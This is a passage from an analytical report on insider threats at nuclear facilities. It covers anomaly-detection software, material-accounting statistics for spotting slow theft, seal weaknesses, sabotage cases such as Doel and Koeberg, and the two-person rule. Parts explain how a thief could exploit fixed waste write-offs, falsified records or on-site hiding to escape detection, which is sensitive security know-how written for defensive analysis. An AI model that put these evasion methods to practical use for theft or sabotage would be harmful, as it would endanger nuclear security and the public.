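Because staged tests are difficult, some researchers have tried to detect insiders from data that sites already record. *Phase I Closeout Report* (Williams, Abbott and Charlton, 2020) describes installing a commercial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, in the access control system of a research reactor at the University of Texas at Austin. Over 90 days, the network collected 13,653 data points from access controls and 694 from intrusion sensors.

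The researchers found clear patterns even at a university laboratory with irregular hours. Undergraduates as a group arrived at widely varying times, but the individual students whose records the researchers examined kept much narrower hours. The software could therefore compare people with their own habits as well as with their group. The team also prepared three scenarios: trying to reach the alarm system's control panel, trying to enter the reactor bay after hours, and scouting the fuel store.

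Williams and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The plan included video and radiation monitors, but the data came only from access controls and intrusion sensors. The researchers also devised the scenarios themselves, so a success would show that the software can spot the behaviour they anticipated, which a real insider might avoid.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The reactor's access system recorded about 150 data points a day. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce about 550 false alarms a year. If it also caught one real attempt that year, only about 1 alarm in 550 would be genuine, and staff might well have stopped taking the alarms seriously. Williams and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that no single deviation is evidence of a threat, and compare the method to the way a doctor checks several vital signs before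 making a diagnosis.

The follow-up, *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2023), includes an example of an innocent person who would be flagged. Jane, a fictional undergraduate, visits a sensitive area several times because her adviser has invited her to observe a project, and nobody tells the security staff. Her hours are normal but her movements are new, so her risk score goes up. The paper treats this partly as a failure of policy, since security should have known about the change in her role. Such false alarms could be common, though, at a laboratory where people often change projects.

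Conversely, the method may miss a thief who sticks to a routine. It assumes that an insider will deviate from normal patterns of work, but most known insiders used the access that came with their jobs. Leonid Smirnov, who stole the uranium from Luch, had authorized access to it and took small quantities while colleagues were out of the room. Entry records alone would probably have shown an ordinary working day. Williams and colleagues also note that the networks need a lot of training data, may not transfer from one site to another, and need protection from attack themselves.

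Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat*, reviewed AI tools for countering insiders for the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They cover six uses, from checking identity documents to finding anomalies in nuclear material accounts. Because so few insider incidents are known, developers have to judge their systems by substitute measures, which may not predict real performance. A missed insider could lead to a theft, and an innocent person could lose their job over a false alarm. The reviewers therefore want the software to support human decisions rather than replace them, and they warn that people tend to trust its output even when it is wrong.

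Another option is to monitor the equipment instead of the staff. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation* (2024) used machine learning to detect deliberate disturbances in the operation of the AGN-201 research reactor. The study looked for signs of misuse for weapons purposes, not for insiders, so it is only indirect evidence. But a method like this could detect a change to the reactor even if the person who made it had a valid badge and behaved normally.

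## Slow theft that material accounting may not see

A thief who keeps to an ordinary routine may give colleagues and monitoring software nothing to notice. Material accounting is meant to detect the missing material, but it detects a large, sudden loss much more easily than one that builds up in small amounts over months.

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in which an insider takes the wanted amount in a single act, from protracted theft, in which the insider repeatedly takes small quantities from one place or several. It warns that protracted theft can begin with material that the site guards less strictly. Each removal from a Category III area may pose little risk, but together they could add up to an amount in a higher category.

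### The material balance

Operators divide a site into areas and keep a separate account for each. At the end of each balance period, the time between two physical inventories, they calculate:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here, "shipments" means everything recorded as leaving the area, including waste. The result can be negative. If an area should hold 220 kg and staff measure 220.5 kg, the difference is −0.5 kg, an apparent gain.

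Where all the material stays in countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the IAEA expects a difference of exactly zero. Any other result points to a problem, often a bookkeeping mistake. In bulk processing, where staff handle powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a nonzero difference even if nobody has made a mistake or stolen anything.

One reason is that every measurement contains some error. Staff weigh a batch, analyse a small sample to find its uranium or plutonium content, and measure the isotopes. The sample may not represent the whole batch, and the instruments may be slightly off. Some material also sticks inside pipes, filters and other equipment, where it is hard to measure, and more goes into waste in low concentrations.

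The standard deviation of the inventory difference measures how far it typically strays from zero when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of results in that case lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95 percent within two. Analysts calculate the standard deviation by combining the errors in the four terms of the balance. For example, the standard deviations might be 0.2 kg for the opening stock, 0.7 kg for receipts, 0.65 kg for shipments and 0.2 kg for the closing stock. If the errors are independent, the squares of these standard deviations add up, and the combined standard deviation is about 1 kg (√(0.04 + 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.04)).

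The IAEA publishes the standard deviations it expects of different plants, as a share of the material they handle. The values date from the 1970s, and the IAEA considers them achievable in normal operation.

| Type of plant or store | Expected standard deviation | For 1,000 kg of material |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg |
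| Uranium in reprocessing | 0.8% | 8 kg |
| Plutonium in reprocessing | 1% | 10 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 40 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 250 kg |

Material accounting is hardest at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. At a plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, the expected standard deviation of the annual material balance is 10 kg, more than the 8 kg that makes up a significant quantity. If the operator accepts false alarms 5 percent of the time, the balance would detect the loss of 8 kg only about 20 percent of the time.

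### Where to set the alarm

Because some difference is normal, somebody has to set a threshold above which staff investigate. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg and the threshold is 1.65 kg, error alone will exceed the threshold about 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing.

If an insider removes 0.3 kg in every balance period, the average difference rises from zero to 0.3 kg, so measurement error has to add another 1.35 kg to set off the alarm. This happens in about 9 percent of periods, only slightly more often than at a plant with no thief.

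A lower threshold catches more thefts but raises more false alarms:

| Threshold | False alarms | Alarms if 0.3 kg is missing | Alarms if 3 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 16% | 24% | 98% |
| 1.65 kg | 5% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 kg | 0.1% | 0.3% | 50% |

No threshold in the table works well for the small theft. With a 1 kg threshold, the operator would get a false alarm in about one of every six periods without theft and would still miss the thief three times out of four. Better measurement helps more than changing the threshold. If the operator could cut the standard deviation to 0.1 kg, a 0.165 kg threshold would catch the 0.3 kg loss 91 percent of the time, with the same 5 percent false alarm rate.

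False alarms are expensive because they can halt processing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* sets the accounting rules for commercial American plants that process large amounts of weapons-usable material. If an alarm there suggests the sudden loss of more than 5 "formula kilograms" (5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium), the operator has to telephone the NRC within 24 hours and normally has to suspend the processing involved until it has finished investigating.

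The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations instead bases the threshold on the required probability of detecting a given loss and the standard deviation of the measurement. To detect a 5 kg loss 95 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the operator can set the threshold at 3.35 kg and will almost never have a false alarm. If the standard deviation is 2 kg, the threshold has to fall to 1.7 kg, and about 20 percent of periods with no loss will set off an alarm. Poor measurements therefore lead to more false alarms, which gives the operator a reason to measure more precisely.

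All these calculations assume that the operator knows its own standard deviation. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain why it may not. Analysts can estimate an instrument's error from the physics of the measurement or by comparing different people's repeated measurements of the same items. The comparison often shows larger errors than the physics predicts, partly because inspectors use their instruments in changing conditions and on items unlike those used for calibration.

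A wrong estimate of the standard deviation can hide a theft or cause more false alarms. If the true value is 1 kg but the operator believes it is 2 kg, the operator will set the alarm threshold at 3.3 kg and detect a 3 kg theft only 38 percent of the time, instead of 91 percent. If the true value is 1.5 kg and the operator believes it is 1 kg, the false alarm rate will rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

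### Adding up the differences

Analysts can look for a slow theft by adding up the inventory differences from many periods. In the example, the thief has taken 3.6 kg after 12 periods. If the random errors are independent from one period to the next, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total grows to only about 3.5 kg instead of 12 kg. A test on the total, again with 5 percent false alarms, detects the theft 27 percent of the time after 12 periods and 44 percent of the time after 25.

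This is better than 9 percent, but the thief may have finished by then. Running the single-period test 12 times is no substitute, because it would raise at least one alarm 67 percent of the time if the thief were at work and 46 percent of the time if nobody were stealing. Staff who had already explained away several false alarms might not investigate the next one thoroughly.

The total can be more sensitive than this example suggests, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If staff measure the closing stock 0.5 kg too low, this period's difference is 0.5 kg too high and the next one is 0.5 kg too low, so the errors cancel in the sum. When stock measurements are the main source of error, a test on the total can therefore be much better than a test on each period.

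The chance of detection may also not improve at all, because some errors are systematic, meaning that they stay the same from one measurement to the next, as with a scale that always reads slightly low. Repeating the measurement does not reduce these errors, and a steady theft looks the same in the accounts as a steady bias. If the whole 1 kg standard deviation in the example came from an error that never changed, the standard deviation of the total would be 12 kg after 12 periods, and the chance of detecting the thief would still be 9 percent.

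Real plants have both kinds of error. Operators reduce the systematic part by measuring reference materials of known content and correcting for the bias they find. American plants must calibrate against standards traceable to national ones. Some bias always remains because operators can only estimate it.

Other tests are designed to reach a decision sooner. In Page's test, analysts add each new difference to a running total, subtract a fixed allowance, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.2 kg and differences of 0.6, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 kg, the total goes from 0.4 kg to zero, then to 0.5 kg and 1.2 kg. If no material is being lost, the total keeps returning to zero, while a steady loss makes it climb until it crosses a limit. Because of the resets, analysts do not have to detect a loss that starts in the third year against two years of unrelated errors.

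*Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared Page's test with a modified version and with another test that reaches a decision as the data arrive. It judged them by the expected time to detect a loss and the chance of detecting an abrupt one. These measures can favour different tests, so an operator worried about both slow and abrupt theft may want to run more than one. It then has to raise the thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate down.

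### Accounting more often

An operator can also estimate its material balance more often. In near-real-time accounting, it does so every few days or weeks from measurements taken while the plant is running, instead of waiting for a full inventory.

The benefit of more frequent balances depends on the kind of theft. Suppose the standard deviation of an annual balance is 1 kg, and nearly all of it comes from random errors in measuring the material that passes through. The standard deviation of a monthly balance is then about 0.29 kg. If an insider takes 1 kg in one day, an annual balance detects the loss 26 percent of the time. Twelve monthly balances detect it in the right month about 80 percent of the time, even with the threshold raised so that a year without theft still has only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Investigators also learn of the loss within a month, while records and memories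 are fresh.

If the insider instead takes 0.3 kg evenly over the year, the monthly loss is only 0.025 kg, far below 0.29 kg. Adding up the 12 balances gives the same 9 percent chance as the annual balance, because the year's material and its errors are the same. More frequent accounting can reveal a slow theft earlier if the thief takes enough, but by itself it adds little evidence.

Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, compared a single cumulative test each year with more frequent tests, over periods of one and two years. They distinguish between tests evaluated at a fixed date and tests that can raise an alarm as soon as the data justify it. They argue that the second approach suits near-real-time accounting because it gives the operator credit for early detection, which a year-end comparison would miss.

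### Counting items, and trusting their seals

Where possible, operators avoid relying on statistics to account for bulk material by putting it into numbered, sealed containers. Staff measure the contents once and then mainly check that each container is present and its seal intact. A missing container is a definite discrepancy.

Staff need to check only some of the containers. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to obtain the target amount. Suppose a store has 500 containers of 0.5 kg each and the target amount is 5 kg, so D is 10. Staff would have to check 103 for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one emptied container, and 185 for a 99 percent chance.

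The formula assumes that staff will recognize an emptied container when they pick it, which is reasonable if all or most of the material is gone. The IAEA calls this a "gross defect" and distinguishes it from a partial defect and from a "bias defect", in which only a small fraction is missing. Detecting a bias defect requires a precise measurement, which is slower and reintroduces the problem of measurement error.

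Seals are supposed to make these measurements unnecessary, but Bunn and Sagan report that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated all 120 types of commonly used seal it examined, in ways that the usual inspections would not have detected. An intact seal is therefore weaker evidence than staff often assume, although the result does not show how often an insider would succeed, because the team were specialists looking for weaknesses. An operator can compensate by watching the storage area, controlling the supply of seals and measuring a few sealed containers at random.

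### What the detection goals require

The IAEA and the United States both set goals for detecting missing material. IAEA inspectors look for diversion by a government, while American accounting rules are meant to catch thefts from a plant.

| | IAEA inspections | American rules for commercial plants |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
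| Sudden loss | Enough checks to conclude that no abrupt diversion of this amount took place during the calendar year | 95% chance of detection within 3 working days or 7 calendar days, depending on the material |
| Missing items | Random checks, commonly with a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection | 99% chance of detection within 3 working days to 60 calendar days, depending on the item and its location |
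| Slow loss | Enough checks to conclude that this amount did not go missing over a balance period | Analysis of trends in each processing unit, with no required chance of detection |

The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

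American operators also have to take a physical inventory at least every six months. They have to investigate if the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the inventory difference, reaches 0.1 percent of the material that has passed through their accounts. They also have to investigate any inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed minimum, which is 300 g for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In the example with a 1 kg standard deviation, the three-standard-error threshold is 3 kg. If 0.3 kg were lost between each inventory and the next, the measured difference would exceed that threshold about once in 290 inventories. To find such a loss earlier, the rules rely on trend analysis within individual processing units, where the amounts and the errors are smaller.

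IAEA goals are not designed for insiders, because the agency has no formal authority over theft by individuals. But the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that if a country's accounts are good enough for inspectors to catch a dishonest operator, they also make it easier for an honest operator to catch an employee stealing material.

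An insider is in one respect easier to catch than a government, which can order a whole plant to keep false records. The insider usually has honest colleagues who measure and record the same material. But an insider may be content to sell much less material than a government needs for a bomb. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, therefore wants accounting systems to include a quantitative and timely method for detecting protracted theft by insiders.

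### Large differences at real plants

Some plants have reported inventory differences that would be alarming if they were thefts. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg short of plutonium. The shortfall had built up over about 25 years, during which the plant handled roughly 6,900 kg. Officials later attributed most of it to radioactive decay and to plutonium that had gone into waste, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

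That is more than seven significant quantities, but only about 0.9 percent of the plutonium handled, in line with the 1 percent that the IAEA expects at such plants. The 1 percent applies to a single balance, however, and random errors should largely have cancelled out over 25 years. A persistent measurement bias is the most likely explanation, but it cannot be distinguished from a slow loss using the accounts alone.

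At a neighbouring plant that made plutonium fuel, a discrepancy of about 70 kg had built up by 1994, mostly from dust inside the equipment. The operator had to clean out the equipment to recover the material, which reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. Here there is physical evidence for the innocent explanation, because most of the missing material was found.

At Sellafield, in north-west England, the accounts showed a real loss, but staff were slow to believe it. A pipe at its THORP reprocessing plant broke and leaked dissolved fuel into a sealed cell for about eight months before staff found the leak in April 2005. The liquid contained more than 150 kg of plutonium. Less material was reaching the measuring tanks than expected from the fuel records, which eventually led staff to inspect the cell with a camera. Nobody had stolen anything and the operator recovered the liquid, but if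 a loss of about 20 significant quantities can go unrecognized for months, a much smaller theft could too.

Some inventory differences are never satisfactorily explained. In 1965, American officials could not account for more than 90 kg of highly enriched uranium at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Investigators have disagreed ever since about whether it was lost in processing or diverted to Israel. Later clean-up recovered some uranium from the site, but too late to settle what had happened.

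Most differences are probably innocent. They include gains as well as losses, they often shrink when staff clean out equipment or measure waste more carefully, and they tend to be largest at plants that handle the most material in the forms that are hardest to measure. But a theft would also be hardest to see at those plants, and even when most of a difference has an innocent explanation, the rest could include a small theft.

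### The theft at Luch

The 1992 theft at Luch shows that the statistics matter little if the accounts already allow for a loss. The site, in Podolsk near Moscow, processed uranium enriched to 90 percent. Over several months, Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of it in some two dozen small portions. Bunn and Sagan call him Leonid, while some other accounts call him Yuri.

Luch treated a fixed percentage of the uranium as an unavoidable loss in processing and wrote it off. Smirnov lost less than the allowance and kept the difference. The books did not show the theft because the write-off covered it. For example, if a plant processes 100 kg, writes off 2 kg and loses only 1 kg, a worker can take the other 1 kg and the books will balance exactly. The inventory difference is then zero, so no threshold or cumulative test will raise an alarm.

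An operator can prevent this by measuring its waste instead of assuming how much material is in it. American plants now have to substantiate the amount of material in everything they discard. The measurements still have errors, as the 25 percent standard deviation for waste stores shows, but a worker can no longer rely on a fixed allowance that nobody checks.

Luch did not catch Smirnov. In October 1992 he was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer when he met some acquaintances at Podolsk railway station. Police suspected the acquaintances of stealing batteries, arrested the whole group, and then found the uranium. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

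The stolen material contained about 1.35 kg of uranium-235, about 5 percent of the IAEA's significant quantity and 27 percent of the amount in the American detection goals. A plant could therefore meet either goal and still miss a theft of this size. Such thefts still matter because a buyer could combine material from several thieves, or one thief could continue for years.

### How repetition exposes a thief

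Even if each accounting test has only a 9 percent chance of catching a slow thief, other defences may still catch the thief, who has to take the material, hide it and get it past the exit many times. The IAEA advises analysts to take account of the higher chance of detection when an insider repeats the same act.

If searches and monitors at the exit have a 10 percent chance of catching the thief each time, and the chances are independent, a thief who leaves with material 25 times has a 93 percent chance of getting caught (1 − 0.9^25). An insider who takes everything at once faces that 10 percent chance only once. The slow thief's cumulative chance of getting caught passes 50 percent at the seventh exit, after taking little more than a quarter of the total.

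Smirnov made about as many removals as the thief in this example, and nobody at Luch stopped him. One case isn't enough to measure a site's defences, but it suggests that the chance of detecting each removal was well below 10 percent. If that chance were 2.7 percent, a thief would have even odds of completing 25 removals.

The 93 percent figure assumes that each exit is an independent chance of detection. That is reasonable if guards choose people to search at random each day. It is much less reasonable for an exit monitor, which cannot detect amounts below a certain limit. If the monitor misses an amount one day, it will probably miss the same amount the next, so 25 exits may give little more chance of detection than one.

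Partial dependence between exits can greatly reduce the chance of catching the thief. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the monitor cannot detect the thief's portions, and a 50 percent chance that it detects each one 20 percent of the time. The average chance of detection per exit is still 10 percent, but the chance of catching the thief over 25 exits falls from 93 to about 50 percent. More exits would hardly raise that chance, because a thief still uncaught by then is almost certainly one the monitor cannot detect.

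Operators therefore need checks that do not share this weakness. The IAEA recommends metal detectors alongside radiation detectors at pedestrian exits, as well as random searches. It also recommends that staff investigate repeated alarms involving prohibited items, because an insider may be testing how sensitive the detectors are.

A thief can also make fewer trips through the exit by hiding the material on site and removing it all at once. In the example, this cuts the chance of getting caught there from 93 to 10 percent. The IAEA asks analysts to test both versions of the plan, and notes that the operator has to detect a protracted theft before the insider accumulates the target amount, whether on or off the site.

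Hiding material on site is also risky for the thief. A colleague may find it, or staff may notice the shortage at the next inventory while the material is still inside the fence. Inventories and searches inside the process area therefore give the operator more chances to catch the thief than exit searches alone.

Each inventory should give staff another chance to notice a slow theft, but an insider who can alter the accounts can make the recorded stock match what is left. The difference between the two then stays near zero at every inventory. An insider can also change the recorded contents of a container instead of the total. The books then balance, and only somebody who measures the container again can find the shortage.

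American plants therefore need checks that can detect data falsified by any one employee, whatever their position. The production department cannot run the accounts, and the work of one person or unit must serve as a check on another's. Staff must also document and sign for each transfer between areas that different people are responsible for. To hide a removal, an insider may then have to alter records that other people hold, and do so again for each later removal.

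## Sabotage, where nothing has to leave the site

A thief who steals slowly has to get past the exit many times, and each removal leaves the site with less material than it should hold. A saboteur does the damage inside the site, so an exit search finds nothing. The material stays in its recorded location, so an inventory finds nothing missing.

An insider may also have a lawful reason to handle the target. Plants employ people to take machines apart and switch systems off, so a harmful act may look just like maintenance. In the earlier example, three measures together had an 84 percent chance of catching a nonviolent clerk who tried to carry a box out of a locked room. If the clerk wants only to damage the contents, the exit search no longer matters and the figure falls to 60 percent. If the clerk also has a scheduled task in the room, the entry log looks normal and the figure falls to 50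 percent. That assumes a watching colleague can always tell damage from repair. A colleague who mistakes damage for repair half the time would catch the clerk only 25 percent of the time.

How soon staff notice the damage depends on the equipment. A running machine usually shows a fault quickly, and the plant may shut down automatically. Standby equipment can sit broken until somebody tests it or needs it. The IAEA warns that an insider might tamper with safety equipment in this way to prepare for later sabotage.

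### Vital areas and backup systems

At American plants in the early 1980s, vital areas were usually locked and alarmed rooms inside the fenced protected area. Staff needed management's permission to enter, and a card reader recorded each entry, according to *Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* (1983), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. These controls stop an outsider, but many insiders have permission to enter. The audit quotes an NRC official who wrote in 1982 that "access control measures were never intended to be effective against the insider". The official wanted other assurances of staff integrity to replace or supplement these controls.

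Backup systems give better protection. Reactor designers already install backup equipment in case something breaks, often in separate places so that one fire or flood cannot destroy it all. The IAEA notes that this may force a saboteur to defeat several systems, which takes more time and gives colleagues more chances to notice. It advises operators to restrict information about these designs. It also suggests storing spare parts away from the installed equipment and checking them often, so that one person cannot easily destroy both.

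Backup systems protect less well against sabotage than against random failure. Suppose a plant has three safety systems, any one of which is enough to keep it safe, and each fails 1 percent of the time when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. That figure doesn't apply if one technician services all three and wants them to fail. The risk then depends on whether the technician can reach all three before anyone discovers the first fault.

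Designers have not always planned for sabotage. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Design for the Reduction of Vulnerability to Industrial Sabotage*, reactor designs gave a great deal of inherent protection, but the agency treated sabotage as a matter for plant security rather than a design requirement.

### Looking for combinations of failures

A harmful release may require several failures, so the IAEA asks operators to identify the combinations of actions that could cause a release. Analysts usually work backwards from the release, asking which failures would cause it and then what would cause each of those, until they reach individual pieces of equipment and the rooms that hold them.

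For example, analysts at a hypothetical site might find that losing rooms 1 and 2, rooms 1 and 3, or room 4 alone would cause a harmful release. Protecting rooms 1 and 4 blocks all three combinations, because each includes one of those rooms. The operator could therefore make rooms 1 and 4 vital areas and spend less on rooms 2 and 3.

This works against outsiders, but an insider who may enter room 1 needs to reach only one of the less protected rooms as well, and an insider who may enter room 4 needs no other room. Analysts therefore have to compare the list of combinations with the list of who may enter each room. The operator can then limit access so that no one person can enter every room in a combination, or apply the two-person rule in room 4. It could also redesign the plant so that the loss of room 4 alone would not cause a release. Real lists of combinations are secret because a saboteur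 could use them to choose targets.

### Official counts

Bunn and Sagan report that the NRC counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 American reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

The GAO audit covers a slightly later period, from 1976 to June 1982, in which the NRC recorded 510 security events at power plants. Of these, 346 were bomb threats, and staff found a device in only three of those cases. None of the 510 was radiological sabotage, meaning a deliberate act that could release enough radioactivity to endanger the public. But in 1980–82 the NRC recorded 11 possibly deliberate acts against equipment in vital areas, all apparently by employees. It considered one serious enough to report to Congress, and investigators decided that the probable culprit had wanted to harass or embarrass the operator.

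These counts are more than forty years old, and they cannot be added together because they overlap and use different definitions. The totals also depend on how incidents are classified. The NRC's *Safeguards Summary Event List* (1992) separates tampering and vandalism from sabotage, and divides sabotage by whether it could endanger the public through radiation. Ruining an expensive machine without risking a radioactive release would not count as radiological sabotage.

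### Koeberg, San Onofre and Doel

Bunn and Sagan consider the 1982 attack on the Koeberg plant in South Africa the most spectacular known case. Rodney Wilkinson, the contractor who had stolen the plant's blueprints, set off explosives on the steel vessel built to hold a reactor core. The core had not built up the intense radioactivity that makes a release dangerous, but only because the plant had not begun operating. Wilkinson escaped and later described the attack in interviews with the journalist David Beresford.

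At San Onofre in California, staff found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator in late October 2012. An internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering, according to KPBS's *Possible Tampering Found At San Onofre* (2012). The generator would probably have malfunctioned if needed in a power failure, according to HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System*. Both reactors were already shut down, which left a large safety margin.

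Southern California Edison, which operated San Onofre, reviewed station logs, interviewed employees and tightened security. Utility Dive, a trade publication, linked the suspicion that a disgruntled employee was responsible to bitter contract negotiations and low morale. The FBI knew of the incident, according to Raftery (2012), but the news reports name no suspect. In 2014 Bunn and Sagan still called it "apparent" insider sabotage.

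On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium shut down automatically after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. About 65,000 litres drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Within days Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention" (Nuclear Engineering International, 2014). Someone had also disguised the act, which makes an accident very unlikely.

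The sabotage badly damaged the turbine, which is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but did not harm the reactor. The plant's protection system shut the reactor down without anyone having to recognize the sabotage, though it did not save the turbine.

AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) reports that the reactor came back on line on 19 December 2014, four and a half months later, and that the repair cost €30 million. The Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the repair and the outage together at nearly €140 million, so most of the cost came from the outage. Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* reports a police appeal that mentions more than €100 million in repairs, a figure that probably includes some of the outage losses.

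### Finding the culprit afterwards

Doel should have been relatively easy to solve. The operator said no outsiders had entered the plant, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014), and prosecutors later said the culprit "must be an employee or a subcontractor". But the plant had not matched access rights closely to individual jobs, so too many people could have reached the spot, and no camera covered it. More than five years later, police were still publishing a composite portrait and asking for witnesses. The Brussels Times (2021) reported that the inquiry had ended inconclusively after seven years, and BRF dates the closing of the file to 2022.

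Investigators never established a motive either. Belgium's head of threat analysis said in December 2014 that they were focusing on terrorism, and that the culprit had prepared the act for a long time. A frustrated employee was another possibility. Alex Polfliet, an energy expert who has worked for environmental groups, argues in a 2024 book that Doel had a wider security problem. Polfliet points to two attempted acts of sabotage in the preceding weeks, and to two employees who had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State. In the months after the sabotage, the plant reportedly dismissed 60 people over security concerns. As BRF notes, none of this proves who drained the oil, and nobody claimed responsibility.

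Polfliet also asks whether the original suspects still work in the same part of the plant. A saboteur who is never identified may keep their job and site access, and so have the chance to try again.

A saboteur who wants publicity is easier to find than one who does not, and in two cases where the culprits are known, they told the story themselves. Wilkinson spoke to a journalist. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1979, somebody poured a caustic substance on 62 of 64 new fuel elements, which were not yet radioactive, according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*. A month later two trainee operators held a press conference and said they had done it to expose safety problems. The Texas Observer (1981) reported that the NRC rejected most of their claims and a court convicted them.

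Staff may also lose time by assuming that a colleague made a mistake. The NRC's *Licensee Response to Indications of Tampering, Vandalism, or Malicious Mischief* (1996) describes two such cases. In one, on a Friday in July 1995, staff at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found a piece of safety equipment in the wrong position. They assumed it was an error, and managers did not hear of it until the following Tuesday. The operator took six days to decide that it could not rule out tampering.

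At St. Lucie in Florida, staff found suspicious faults in May 1996. Managers decided to alert the security force, but nobody did. Staff found 11 deliberately damaged locks in vital areas in July and three more cases in August. The NRC warned that the security staff's ability to identify a culprit "diminishes severely as time elapses". Treating every fault as suspected sabotage would be impractical because equipment often fails for ordinary reasons, but calling the security staff takes little time.

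### Does it matter that most saboteurs had a grievance?

Nobody in these cases caused a harmful release, and few seem to have wanted one. The NRC believed that disgruntled employees and people taking reprisals in contract disputes had committed the 11 acts in vital areas. In *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, a 1980 study for the NRC, Mullen, Davidson and Jones found that the typical insider saboteur acted alone and on impulse, within two years of being hired. The motives were psychological problems, disgruntlement and revenge. Typical thieves planned their crimes and acted between their sixth and tenth years of employment. But the study drew mostly on other industries, and its database contained only seven nuclear events.

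Bunn and Sagan accept that the acts of sabotage at Koeberg and San Onofre appear to have been messages to management, but they argue that such cases show how dangerous an insider with worse aims could be. That description fits Koeberg poorly, because Wilkinson was working with an armed political movement. Koeberg therefore strengthens their argument, since it shows that an organization can recruit and train an insider for a planned attack.

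Their reply is convincing about access, because an employee who can damage one piece of safety equipment out of anger could have damaged it for any other reason. It is less convincing about the consequences, because a harmful release may require several failures. The saboteur would have to know which failures to cause, reach all the equipment involved and finish before anyone noticed. Cases of impulsive damage do not show whether an insider could do this, and neither does the absence of a release, since almost nobody in the record seems to have tried.

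A worker with a grievance can also endanger a nuclear plant without wanting to cause a release. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, either of which is enough, and each independently fails 2 percent of the time when needed. Both then fail 0.04 percent of the time. If the worker secretly disables one and the main power supply fails before anybody finds the damage, the chance of having no backup power is 2 percent, fifty times as high.

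Frequent inspections help whatever the saboteur's motive. Mullen and colleagues judged inspections by operating staff to be the most effective way to stop attempted sabotage. For example, an insider might have to disable three separate systems but be able to reach only one a week. If staff inspect all the systems every week and notice each disabled one 60 percent of the time, they miss the first fault 40 percent of the time and miss both faults the following week 16 percent of the time. The insider therefore reaches the third system undiscovered only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.16). If staff inspected only once a month, on a known date, the insider could disable all three systems between inspections. Mullen and colleagues found that inspections work better when they are unannounced and random as well as frequent.

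## The two-person rule and its limits

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present for sensitive work, each able to see the other and the material. This puts a witness in the room during the work, whereas an inspection can find damage only after a saboteur has done it. At Luch, Leonid Smirnov took uranium while colleagues were out of the room. Under the rule, leaving him alone with it would itself have been a violation.

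### The second person as a detector

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance of an inner area whenever anyone is inside, and names the two-person rule as one way to provide it. Both people must be authorized to be there and have an unobstructed view of each other and of the nuclear material. Each must be able to recognize an unauthorized act or an incorrect procedure and report it safely, early enough for guards to stop the material from leaving.

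The two-person rule raises an alarm only if the partner is looking, recognizes the wrong act, and reports it. Suppose a partner is looking 90 percent of the time, recognizes 70 percent of the wrong acts they see, and reports 80 percent of those. The chance of an alarm is about 50 percent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8), even if two people are logged in the room on every shift. If better training raises recognition from 70 to 90 percent, the chance of an alarm rises to 65 percent.

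The IAEA also expects the rule to deter some insiders and to make it harder to tamper with the protection system. It suggests using the rule while staff prepare a shipment, when an insider might add material to an authorized load.

### How dual control differs

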